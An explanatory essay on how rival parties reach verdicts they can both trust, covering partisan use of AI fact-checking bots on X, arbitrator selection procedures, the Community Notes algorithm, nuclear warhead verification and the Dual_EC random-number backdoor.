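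The FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard on 17 April 2026 but kept the merger condition. The FTC and eight states also sued three other large advertising agencies. Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites* reports that the agencies accepted ten-year orders not to conspire to withhold advertising from publishers because of the publishers' political content.

NewsGuard is still seeking an injunction against the merger condition. The FTC argues that NewsGuard hasn't shown irreparable harm (Perlman, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*, 2026). At a hearing in the federal appeals court in Washington on 6 October 2026, the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered (MediaPost, *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition*, 2026).

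The FTC has a point about agreements between competitors. If every large agency uses the same list, a publisher with a bad rating has no other large agency to turn to, and the agencies have less reason to develop better ratings. But this concern can't fully justify the merger condition, which also limits what one agency may do on its own.

The case shows that regulators may treat a common standard as a conspiracy, which is a risk for rivals who want to share a corpus. The computer makers who agreed on a speed test were probably safer, since they agreed only on how to measure computers and did not agree to refuse anyone business.

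### Who asks which fact-checker?

On X, anyone can tag Grok or the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, and ask whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1,555,275 such requests in English between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (2026), which summarises their results, reports that the people who asked Grok leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. The two sides had therefore begun to favour different verifiers, even though both could easily use either bot.

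The researchers also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Verdicts from Grok, the bot that Republicans favoured, matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). This is encouraging, but it describes one version of Grok, which xAI can change whenever it likes. The fact-checkers also disagreed with each other often enough that replacing the bots with professionals wouldn't end the arguments.

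People may ask a bot to check a post without believing its answer. *Fact-check?* finds that most requests seem to come from real doubt, but some people tag a bot to mock the person who wrote the post. A study it cites examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok and found that the answers often reached few people. Users also seldom asked about the posts that received Community Notes, X's crowd-written corrections, so readers rarely had a second verdict to compare with Grok's. To find out whether the two sides could share a bot, researchers would have to show Republicans and Democrats the same verdict under different bots' names.

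### What the two sides can do

One remedy is to cite only primary documents that both sides accept, such as court filings, voting records and official statistics. This works well for questions about what a document contains, but the sides may still disagree about what it shows. NewsGuard and Ferguson, for example, agree on the wording of three public statements in which he mentioned the company, but NewsGuard sees them as evidence of retaliation, while Ferguson calls them ordinary remarks about enforcement priorities. No document will settle that disagreement. Likewise, both candidates can accept that the police recorded 2,300 burglaries without agreeing that burglary fell.

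A fact-checker could also show its verdict under each corpus. Voters would see "supported by police records, refuted by the household survey", with the passages behind each verdict. The candidates don't have to agree on anything, and the contradiction might lead someone to ask why fewer burglaries are reported to the police. However, anyone can assemble a corpus to support almost anything, and a verdict based on three blogs may look as respectable as one based on a national survey. Each side should therefore publish its corpus, and its rule for admitting sources, before it knows which claims will be checked. Parallel verdicts also don't help when the parties need a single decision, such as whether an advertising agency should buy space on Newsmax.

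The strictest remedy is to accept only claims that both corpora support. Suppose each corpus supports one false claim in ten and eight true claims in ten, and the two make their errors independently. Then both support

0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of false claims

0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of true claims.

False acceptances fall by a factor of ten, but more than a third of true claims are rejected. The reduction is probably smaller in practice because newspapers on both sides reprint the same agency reports, including their mistakes. A party can also block any claim it dislikes by leaving the relevant documents out of its corpus.

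The two sides would do better to choose their own sources and look for claims that both corpora support than to use only sources that two rating systems both approve. Of the five outlets in the table, only CNN both scores above 60 and is rated generally reliable on Wikipedia's list, and few conservatives would accept a corpus that consisted of CNN.

For the mayor and her opponent, that means agreeing only that the police recorded 8% fewer burglaries while the share of households reporting a break-in to the survey rose by a quarter. Both candidates can accept this as long as each concedes that the other's source reports its numbers honestly. Neither may want to campaign on it, but a debate moderator could hold them both to it.

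## How do opposed parties choose a panel of people?

When no proof, test or document can settle a dispute, the parties need people to decide it. A landlord and tenant whose lease lets the rent rise to "a fair level" need a surveyor they both accept. Companies in a contract dispute often hire an *arbitrator*, a private judge whose ruling they agree in advance to obey. Each side usually has a good idea which candidates would favour it, so the two sides want different ones.

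Suppose an agency gives the landlord and tenant a list of five surveyors, a to e. Surveyor a tends to set the highest rents and e the lowest, so the landlord ranks them a, b, c, d, e and the tenant ranks them in the opposite order. Both sides know this.

### Three procedures, five names

Under *alternate strikes*, the parties take turns to remove a name until only one remains:

1. The landlord strikes e.
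2. The tenant strikes a.
3. The landlord strikes d.
4. The tenant strikes b.

That leaves c. If the tenant had gone first, the result would have been the same.

Under *shortlisting*, one party writes a shortlist and the other picks from it. If the landlord writes the list, the result depends on how many names it must contain:

- With two names, the landlord lists a and b, and the tenant picks b.
- With three names, the landlord lists a, b and c, and the tenant picks c.
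- With four names, the landlord lists a, b, c and d, and the tenant picks d.

A tenant who agrees to a two-name list has in effect agreed to b. If the two sides argue about the length of the list, they are again arguing about the surveyor, as the relocation claim predicts.

In the third procedure, each side names one member of a panel of three, and those two members agree on a neutral chair. Barberà and Coelho (2024), in *Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise*, say many arbitration institutions use this rule when a lot of money is at stake. Here the landlord would name a and the tenant would name e. If each of them votes for the side that chose them, the chair decides the case, so the parties have hired three surveyors and still have to agree on one. If they choose the chair by each striking one of the remaining names, the chair is c.

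All three procedures can lead to c, but c is only the middle of the agency's list. If all five surveyors on the list favoured landlords, the tenant would get the middle one of those. So the tenant should ask how the agency chose the five names before worrying about who strikes first.

### Letting the parties settle the length

Barberà and Coelho's solution to the argument about length is to make it part of the procedure. They developed it for a single arbitrator in a 2022 article, *Compromising on Compromise Rules*, and later extended it to panels. One version, which they credit to the economist Hervé Moulin, works like this:

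1. The landlord chooses how many names the shortlist will have.
2. The tenant hears the number and decides which of them will write the list.
3. That party writes the list, and the other picks from it.

If the landlord says two, the tenant chooses to write the list and puts d and e on it, so the landlord picks d. If the landlord says four, the tenant makes the landlord write the list and again gets d. Saying one or five would give the tenant e. The landlord does best by saying three, which leads to c whoever writes the list, just as a child cutting a cake does best to cut it evenly when another child chooses the first slice.

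In the other version, both parties hand in a shortlist at the same time. The longer list is used, and the party with the shorter list picks from it. If the lists are equally long, the first party's is used when the length is odd and the second party's when it is even. Suppose the tenant lists c, d and e. A landlord who lists only a and b must pick from the tenant's list and will choose c. A landlord who lists a, b, c and d has the longer list, and the tenant picks d from it. Listing three names is again the best choice, and the result is again c.

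When the rankings are less tidy, two candidates can be equally good compromises, and the order of moves or the tie-breaking rule determines which one is chosen. Otherwise, neither side gains from its role, so the parties have little reason to fight over who takes which role.

They still have to agree to use the procedure. That is easiest when they sign the lease, before either has seen a list of surveyors.

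### When the two sides partly agree

In practice, the two sides rarely rank arbitrators in exactly opposite orders, because arbitrators also differ in fees, expertise and speed, and both sides may want to avoid a slow one. This overlap ought to make choosing easier, but it also gives each side a reason to misrepresent what it wants.

Suppose the landlord ranks the surveyors a, b, c, d, e as before, while the tenant ranks them b, a, c, d, e. If the landlord starts and both always strike the remaining name they like least, they strike e, d, c and a, which leaves b. But the landlord can get surveyor a by striking b first, because the tenant then likes a best of those who remain.

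The same trick is riskier under *veto-rank*, a common procedure in which the parties act at the same time. With five names, each side secretly vetoes two and ranks the other three, and the surveyor with the best combined ranking wins. If both sides are honest, a and b tie and a lottery decides. If only the landlord tries the trick, vetoing b instead of d, a wins. If the tenant also tries it and vetoes a, both a and b are eliminated and c wins, although both sides would have preferred either a or b.

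De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, found signs of such tactics in labour disputes in New Jersey, where the state's employment relations commission used veto-rank from 1985 to 1996. Unions and employers often vetoed the same people, so their preferences were not strictly opposed. In 249 instances, an employer saw the same two arbitrators on two lists and had used neither in between. In about a third of these, the employer ranked the two in the opposite order the second time. An employer might have changed its mind for other reasons, such as hearing about a recent ruling, so this evidence is only suggestive.

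They also proved that the problem extends beyond veto-rank. Call an outcome acceptable if no other candidate would suit both sides better and neither side ranks the chosen candidate below the middle. No procedure in which both sides make all their choices simultaneously can guarantee an acceptable outcome whenever each side plays its best reply to the other. Shortlisting can, if the shortlist contains just over half the names, because the second side sees the shortlist before it picks.

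De Clippel and colleagues tested whether people behave as this theory assumes by paying 158 students at New York University to choose among five imaginary candidates. A student earned $1 for getting their first choice, 75 cents for their second, and so on down to nothing for their last. Seventy students used veto-rank and 88 used shortlisting with three names. Each student played 40 rounds against changing opponents, with ten rounds for each of four pairs of rankings. Under veto-rank, only 26% to 50% of choices were honest, depending on the rankings.

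The table gives the share of outcomes that were not acceptable. The first player's ranking was always a, b, c, d, e. The "late" columns cover only the groups that met a pair of rankings in the later part of their session, when they had more practice.

| Second player's ranking | Veto-rank, all | Veto-rank, late | Shortlisting, all | Shortlisting, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e, d, c, b, a | 27% | 11% | 18% | 13% |
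| b, a, c, d, e | 9% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| c, b, a, d, e | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| e, c, a, b, d | 21% | 24% | 10% | 6% |

When the rankings were exact opposites, students with some practice did about equally well under both procedures, so two sides that disagree about every candidate would gain little by switching to shortlisting. Shortlisting helped most in the second and fourth rows, where the players had something in common and practice didn't improve veto-rank. Lawyers have more experience than undergraduates but probably know less about the other side's ranking, so the percentages may not apply to real cases.

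Shortlisting helped little in the third row because some students took revenge. Both players ranked b second, which made it an obvious compromise, but the player who wrote the list could leave b out and offer a, d and e. The other player's best choice was then a, worth 50 cents. Some students picked d or e instead, which cost both players money. Many list writers seem to have expected this, and 42% of list writers included b.

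A list of four names would have removed the temptation. Whoever writes the list can leave out only one name. Their best choice is to drop the other side's favourite, and the other side then picks b. Barberà and Coelho's procedure leads to a list of four in this case, because the side that sets the length would do worse with any other number. De Clippel and colleagues didn't test this procedure, but it looks less likely to provoke revenge, since neither side can secure its own favourite.

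### Choosing three at once

JAMS, one of the two main arbitration providers in the United States, uses a form of veto-rank for panels of three. It sends the parties at least ten names. Each side may strike three names and ranks the rest, and the three candidates with the best combined rankings form the panel. Barberà and Coelho show that this method can produce a panel even when both sides would prefer another available one.

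In *Adversarial Selection*, Cohen, Klement and colleagues (2026) propose a different method called the Quantile mechanism. Suppose nine surveyors are numbered from 1, the landlord's favourite, to 9, the tenant's favourite. The landlord leaves one out and sorts the other eight into one group of two and two groups of three. The tenant then picks one surveyor from each group.

The landlord knows that the tenant will take the highest number in every group. The best reply is to leave out 9 and form the groups

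{1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8},

from which the tenant takes 2, 5 and 8. If the tenant does the sorting instead, the groups are {9, 8}, {7, 6, 5} and {4, 3, 2}, and the landlord also ends up with 8, 5 and 2. It makes no difference who sorts.

Alternate strikes would have left 4, 5 and 6. If each side had named its own member, the panel would have been 1, 9 and a chair, probably 5. If members vote according to their leanings on a yes-or-no question, surveyor 5 has the deciding vote on all three panels. The differences matter when members discuss the case or negotiate over an amount. On a panel of 4, 5 and 6, nobody is likely to press either side's case very hard. The panel of 2, 5 and 8 has a member sympathetic to each side without including the two most partisan candidates.

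Cohen and colleagues prove that their method gives the most representative sample of the pool by three standard measures. That suits a jury, which is supposed to represent a community. They cite a study in which prosecutors disproportionately struck younger jurors and defence lawyers older ones, so the youngest and oldest jurors were less likely to serve. A representative sample matters less in a rent dispute, where the parties may only want three competent surveyors.

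### Should each side name its own judge?

In a 2010 lecture in Miami, the well-known arbitrator Jan Paulsson attacked the practice of parties appointing their own arbitrators. Mourre's *Are unilateral appointments defensible?* (2010) summarises his argument that parties have no right to do this and that the practice is incompatible with impartial judgement, because nobody can expect a party to accept a ruling by its opponent's arbitrator. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Are unilateral appointments defensible?* (2009) makes the related point that a party appointing someone alone usually just wants to win, whereas all the members have an equal claim to the parties' confidence if the parties choose every member jointly or a neutral institution does.

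An arbitrator could favour the party that appointed them for two reasons. A landlord may pick someone who already leans towards landlords, which is a *selection effect*. Or an arbitrator with no such leaning may begin to favour the landlord because the landlord appointed them, which is an *affiliation effect*. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, point out that the two are hard to separate using records of past cases, because parties don't choose arbitrators at random.

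Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* describes an experiment that Puig and Strezhnev ran with professional arbitrators. Each arbitrator read about an imaginary case and was randomly assigned either an appointment by one of the parties or a blind appointment, in which the arbitrator doesn't know who made it. Puig and Strezhnev then asked how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. Among the 266 participants, those supposedly appointed by a party were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

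This is a large effect for a fictional appointment with no fee and no prospect of future work. But arbitrators have a lot of discretion over costs, and may have less room for bias when they decide who broke a contract. The experiment also tested individuals, not panels. If the landlord's surveyor and the tenant's surveyor are equally biased in opposite directions, their biases may cancel out and leave the decision to the chair.

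Blind appointments could reduce the affiliation effect. Each side would give its choice to a neutral institution, which would appoint the arbitrators without revealing who chose whom. The parties would have to trust the institution to keep the secret, and they could still choose people who already lean their way. Florence Jaeger, a reader of the Wolters Kluwer article, also doubts that the secret would last. Once the panel discusses the case, an arbitrator whose views suit one party will probably guess that this party chose them.

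Arbitrators can also have sympathies unrelated to who appointed them. *The David Effect* (2017) reports an experiment with 257 international arbitrators on a dispute between an investor and a state. When the state won, the arbitrators were more likely to make the investor pay the state's legal costs if the state was poor than if it was wealthy.

Defenders of party appointment answer that it makes the losing side more willing to accept the result. Several commentators cited by the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2017) think that parties who help create a panel are invested in it and see its decisions as more legitimate. De Clippel and colleagues note that participants often name having a say in who arbitrates as one of arbitration's main attractions. If the loser would otherwise ignore the ruling, party appointment could be more useful even if it makes the panel slightly biased.

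I think this is a good argument for involving the parties, but a weaker one for letting each side appoint its own member. The landlord and tenant also take part in alternate strikes and shortlisting, and neither procedure makes a surveyor feel like one side's representative. Party appointment adds an assurance that someone on the panel will put your case to the others. A foreign company that has to arbitrate in an unfamiliar legal system may value that highly. We can't learn how much from Puig and Strezhnev's experiment, because it measured what arbitrators decide and not what losers do afterwards.

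Governments have begun to take the objection seriously. *The Netherlands Draft Model BIT Abandons Party-Appointed Arbitrators* (Global Arbitration News, 2018) reports that the Dutch government dropped party-appointed arbitrators from its draft model for investment treaties.

### Counting only agreement between opponents

The parties can also let many people vote and accept a verdict only when people who usually disagree support it. Nobody has to choose the members, and neither side can win by packing the panel with its own supporters.

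Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, work this way. Volunteers write notes on posts that they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the project's original name, describes how a program decides which notes to show. It predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

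- μ is the overall mean, or how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
- i_u is the rater's term, which is high for people who like most notes.
- i_n is the note's own term.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint terms of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The program looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. It works out the viewpoint terms from which people rate notes alike, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. X then shows a note only if i_n is at least 0.40. A high rating from the note's own side does little to raise i_n, because the viewpoint terms already account for it.

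A simplified case shows how. Count "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and suppose the mean is 0.5, no rater is unusually generous, and f_u is +1 for everyone on the left and −1 for everyone on the right. If a share p of the left and a share q of the right rate a note as helpful, the best fit is

i_n = (p + q)/2 − 0.5

f_n = (p − q)/2.

Suppose 900 left-wing raters all find a note helpful and 100 right-wing raters all reject it. The note has 90% approval and would win an ordinary vote. But p is 1 and q is 0, so i_n is 0 and X doesn't show the note. Adding another thousand left-wing raters would not change this. If instead 92% of each side find the note helpful, i_n is 0.42 and X shows it.

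The real program estimates all the terms together and penalises large values, so its results are less tidy. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalties as 0.15 for the rater's and note's own terms and 0.03 for the viewpoint terms. Because the penalty on viewpoint terms is one-fifth as large, the program attributes support to shared views where possible. The effect, according to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), is that when people with different viewpoints vote differently on a note, the note gets a large viewpoint term and a small term of its own.

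X publishes the code and the ratings, so a sceptic can rerun the calculation. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran it to study whether notes keep their status. As with the ballot audit, the two sides don't need to trust whoever runs the program, but they do need to trust that the raters are real people who rate sincerely. A group could rate like its opponents for a few months to get a viewpoint term like theirs, then support its own side's notes while appearing to belong to the other side.

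The panel that rates a given note is also often small. The data in *Birdwatch* include 3,261 raters, but half of the 7,088 notes had ten ratings or fewer. A few false converts might be enough to get one of those notes published.

The program also places everyone on a single line. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid reading too much into limited data, and expects to add dimensions as the data grow. Until then, a note about a war between two foreign countries might win support from both left and right, the groups the program can distinguish, while only one country's sympathisers agree with it.

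*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that a note with a low enough score can count against both its author and the people who rated it helpful. This discourages careless rating, but it also rewards raters for guessing what others will say. If they guess well, agreement between opponents is weaker evidence that the note is right.

### The price of requiring agreement

An accurate note can easily fail this test. Suppose a left-wing politician misquotes a statistic and someone posts the correct figure. If 95% of right-wing raters find the note helpful but only half of left-wing raters do, then in the simplified case

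i_n = (0.95 + 0.50)/2 − 0.5 = 0.225,

and nobody else sees the correction. Even if every right-wing rater supported it, the note would need 80% of the left. Just over a fifth of one side can therefore keep any note hidden. Lowering the threshold would let more notes through, but some of them would have the support of only one side, and the other side would have less reason to trust any of them.

On X, a post stays up without a correction if raters reach no verdict, which benefits the person who posted it. The same problem arises if a hundred surveyors vote on the rent and the old rent continues until both camps agree. Surveyors who sympathise with tenants can block every increase by voting against it, so the landlord would never accept such a panel. The lease has to say what happens without a verdict, and the outcome should be one that neither side would choose to wait for, such as a rise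 in line with inflation.

A party can also prevent a decision by stopping the panel from forming. Barberà and Coelho describe how appointments to Spain's judicial bodies stalled for years because the main parties couldn't reach the required two-thirds majority in parliament. The United States stopped the World Trade Organization's appeals panel from working by blocking new members. The landlord and tenant can protect themselves with a deadline, after which the agency strikes names for a party that hasn't acted.

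They can also get more agreement from a divided panel by asking it easier questions. Surveyors who never agree that 1,050 a month is the fair rent might still agree that 950 is too low and 1,150 is too high. The lease could then set the rent at the midpoint, 1,050. Each camp would have some incentive to hold out for a range that favors its side, but a surveyor who insisted that 950 was too high would have to defend that to colleagues who know the local rents.

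## How can a device or a random number be made so that neither side could have rigged it?

An instrument can settle some disputes that would otherwise need a panel. A weighbridge shows whether a lorry is overloaded, and a lottery can decide which lorries to weigh. But somebody has to build the weighbridge and draw the lottery numbers, and a rival will suspect whoever does. Rival states face the same problem with instruments for inspecting nuclear warheads.

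### A machine that both sides suspect

Suppose two hostile states agree to dismantle a hundred warheads each. A state could cheat by dismantling a dummy and keeping the real warhead. A radiation detector could expose the dummy, because every warhead contains radioactive material, but a full reading would also reveal secrets about a real warhead's design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this problem with an *information barrier*, in which a computer inside a sealed box reads the detector and people outside see only a green or red light.

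The host, which owns the warhead, fears that the box leaks secrets, and specialists call the host's work to rule this out *certification*. The inspector fears that the light is rigged, and the inspector's work to make sure it reflects a genuine measurement is *authentication*. Alexander Glaser, who studies nuclear verification, told Princeton University (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine show green whenever the host wants.

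Either need is fairly easy to meet without the other. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that each side wants to be the last to examine the machine in private. The host worries that an inspector who goes last could add a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that a host who goes last could add a hidden switch. The inspector also cannot take the machine home after the measurement, because it may still contain secrets.

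The two sides want much the same design, though. Both prefer a simple machine with full documentation and no parts that only one of them understands, and either can veto a design it dislikes. Most such treaties are also reciprocal, so each state will both host inspections and carry them out. MacArthur and his co-authors assume that both states want the treaty to succeed. A state that wanted it to fail could veto every design.

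### Ten copies of the same machine

Their solution is to build several copies:

1. The two sides design the machine together.
2. The host examines all the copies and certifies them.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement, and one or more others to take home.
4. The inspector takes the other copies apart at home.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's site and then use it.

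The host has certified every copy, so it doesn't mind which one the inspector picks. The inspector can dismantle machines that have never been near a warhead.

Suppose there are N copies, the host has rigged t of them, and the inspector dismantles m. The chance that the inspector misses every rigged copy is

C(N − t, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten copies and five dismantled, there are 252 possible choices. If the host rigged one copy, 126 of those choices miss it, so it escapes half the time. But the host gains only if the two sides then use that copy and not one of the other four that remain. The chance of this is

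½ × ⅕ = 1/10.

If the host rigged five copies, only one choice in 252 misses them all. Every remaining copy is then rigged, so the host succeeds with probability 1/252.

| Copies rigged | Inspector finds none | Inspector finds none and the sides use a rigged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 5% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A cheating host therefore does best to rig a single copy, which has a 10% chance of being the one in use. Dismantling more of the other copies doesn't lower that chance, and getting it down to 1% would take a hundred copies. But dismantling nine copies instead of five raises the inspector's chance of finding the rigged one from 50% to 90%. That risk may matter more to a state that would lose the treaty if caught.

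These figures are correct only if dismantling a rigged copy reveals the rigging, which may not be true of a chip that a saboteur altered during manufacture. The shared design must also be sound. If the blueprint contains a weakness that only the host knows about, all ten copies will have that weakness and still match the blueprint.

MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, add that the copies have to stay identical after the inspector chooses. This is hard to ensure when the copy in use is a large machine deep inside the host's territory. They suggest building the machine from modules, which are easier to carry home and examine completely. But the modules shouldn't be too small, because inspectors could lose track of them.

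States have rehearsed parts of this process. In a 2010 exercise under a joint British and Norwegian project, the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to the UK government (2012). *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a scheme with the roles reversed, in which the inspector makes the detectors and the host picks some at random to destroy.

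### A processor from the 1970s

Random dismantling works better if the machine contains less to examine. Most designers of information barriers have said they wanted simplicity, but one prototype ran Windows XP and another ran Linux on an 866 MHz chip. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built their prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions.

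They give two reasons to trust such an old chip. It has so little computing power that a hidden switch would be very hard to fit in, and its makers in the 1970s could hardly have sabotaged it for a warhead inspection that nobody had yet imagined. Hobbyists have also photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its whole circuit, so each side can compare its chip with the reconstruction.

The Apple counts gamma rays at different energies and sorts them into twelve ranges. It then compares the counts with a *template*, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. If M is the new count in a range and T is the template's count, the score is the sum over all twelve ranges of

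(M − T)² / T.

If the template has 1,000 counts in some range and the new item gives 1,100, that range adds 100²/1,000 = 10 to the score. The prototype rejected any item that scored above 100. Kütt and Glaser chose that limit arbitrarily, and two states would have to negotiate it. With a low limit, the device might reject a genuine warhead because of its age or small manufacturing differences, and with a high one it might accept a good fake.

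In the test, a weak cobalt source stood in for the warhead, and the same source with some caesium added stood in for the fake. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the scores clearly separated the two. Each measurement took two to three minutes. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes long, so an expert on each side could read all of it.

The argument from age covers the processor but not the whole machine. Kütt and Glaser had to design two new cards to connect the detector, and one contains a commercial power supply, though they say simpler parts could replace it. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could substitute a new, altered chip. Kütt and Glaser plan to look for ways to confirm a chip's age or to compare its circuit with the original under an X-ray microscope. The machine also has to store the template, which is secret.

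### Comparing warheads without measuring them

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, aims to avoid recording the secret at all. It explains the idea with marbles. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If both buckets contain 340 marbles, the bags matched, but Bob can't tell whether each held 40 or 90.

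If one bag is ten marbles short, Alice could cheat by putting ten extra marbles into one bucket. But Bob will find them unless he happens to leave that pair until last, so she has a one in ten chance of getting away with it, as with the ten machines.

In the warhead version, a beam of neutrons passes through the item and leaves tiny bubbles in a row of detectors, which contain no electronics. The two sides agree on a total for each detector, say 1,200 bubbles, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in its path. The host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles to bring a genuine warhead's count up to that total. If a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles at one position and 800 at another, the host preloads 700 and 400. Both detectors then end up with about 1,200, with random variation of about √1,200 ≈ 35. The inspector could have predicted this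 result without seeing a warhead, so it reveals nothing about the design.

A dummy that adds 600 bubbles at the first position would bring the count there to 1,300. The host could hide this by preloading 600 bubbles instead of 700. To prevent that, the inspector decides at the last moment which preloaded set to use with the suspect item and which to use with a reference warhead that both sides accept. With two items, a cheating host has a 50% chance that each set ends up with the item it was made for. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, in line with a (½)⁵ ≈ 3% chance of cheating successfully five times.

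Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, work out the odds for ten items tested together. The host's best plan is to replace all nine non-reference items with dummies and prepare nine matching sets. There is one chance in ten that the remaining, genuine set goes to the reference warhead. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which might still pass because of random variation. If this happens 10% of the time, the host escapes with probability

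1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10 = 19%.

Repeating the test would lower this.

They also tried the method on aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. When the pattern of cubes matched the reference, the bubble counts were flat, as the theory predicts. The test clearly detected three of the four fakes: a mirror image, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one gave a weaker signal, one that a genuine item would produce by chance about 1.3% of the time. Whether that counts as detection depends on what the two sides agreed. In earlier computer simulations by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, the method also detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. None of these studies tested a real warhead.

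### Where the warhead test could still fail

The test shows only that items are identical. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, notes that they could all be identical empty containers. The inspector therefore needs at least one warhead known to be genuine. The usual suggestion is to take one from a missile the inspector chooses, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. Somebody then has to guard that warhead between inspections, because the inspector needs it each time. Princeton University (2016) still listed obtaining and confirming such a warhead among the unsolved problems.

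A failed test can also leak secrets. If the neutron source never switched on, the detectors would contain only the preloaded bubbles, which are a negative image of the warhead. Even a slight misalignment would outline the warhead's edges. This risk gives a host a reason not to cheat, as Philippe and colleagues note, but an honest host could also reveal secrets by mistake. The two sides also can't easily demonstrate that the system rejects fakes, because a rejection may reveal part of the secret pattern.

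Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before the inspector sees them. The inspector would then learn that some count was wrong but not where, though they think the spread of the counts might still reveal something. They also doubt that states could repeat the test as freely as cryptographers repeat a calculation, since each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours.

Another method uses a second object to hide what a warhead contains. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment in which the inspector measures an item together with a filter whose contents are secret. The inspector can at most work out what the two contain in total. For a real warhead, if the filter held one or two kilograms of plutonium, the total would reveal too little about the warhead to be useful. The inspector still needs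 a genuine reference to compare the item with.

### Numbers that nobody can explain

A saboteur can rig numbers as well as machines. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, published Dual_EC, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. It used two fixed constants, P and Q, which are points on an *elliptic curve*. These points can be added together, so anyone can add Q to itself s times to get sQ. Nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

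At each step, the generator has a secret number s. It releases most of the digits of sQ as its random output and uses sP to produce the next secret number. The standard didn't explain where Q came from. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed why this mattered. If whoever chose Q knew a number e such that P = eQ, then

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

One block of output, plus some guessing to fill in the missing digits, would thus be enough to find the next secret number and predict all later output.

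Shumow and Ferguson couldn't tell whether anyone knew e, and no test of the constants could have shown that nobody did. Inspecting a program that followed the standard would have revealed only the published constants. Citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported in 2013 that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in the standard. NIST withdrew Dual_EC the next year.

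The usual remedy is to derive constants from something nobody could have chosen for the purpose, such as the digits of π. This is the same argument from age that Kütt and Glaser make for the 6502. But a designer still has to choose between π and e, decide how many digits to take, pick a hash function to scramble them, and so on. If there are four such decisions with ten reasonable options each, the designer can try

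10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000

procedures and publish the one with the most convenient result. If one constant in a thousand has a weakness that only the designer knows about, about ten of these procedures will produce a weak constant.

In 2014, Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and colleagues showed how a saboteur could rig supposedly random constants by doing it themselves. They produced elliptic curves by procedures that looked respectable, yet the constants contained the digits BADA55 (in base 16, where A to F are digits). They also calculated that rules like those behind Brainpool, a real set of standard curves, would give a saboteur enough freedom to find a curve with a weakness that only one in a million curves has.

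The old processor is less open to this trick because only a few chips from the 1970s would suit the job, and a saboteur would have needed to prepare one decades ago. For constants, rivals should agree on the whole procedure before anyone can calculate its result, or use a number they have both contributed to.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

A joint random number isn't always necessary. The inspector can choose among ten machines alone, by rolling dice, because an honest host doesn't mind which copy gets used. But in the rent dispute, the landlord and tenant may need a lottery between surveyors a and b, and each cares who wins. In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum explained how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin by telephone. With a hash as the commitment, his idea works like this:

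1. The landlord chooses 0 or 1, adds a long random string and sends the tenant a hash of the two together.
2. The tenant announces 0 or 1.
3. The landlord reveals the choice and the string, and the tenant checks them against the hash.
4. If the two digits match, they hire a. If not, they hire b.

The landlord can't change their digit after hearing the tenant's, and the tenant can't work out the landlord's digit from the hash. If either party chooses at random, each surveyor has a 50% chance of being picked, whatever the other party does. So each party only has to trust their own coin.

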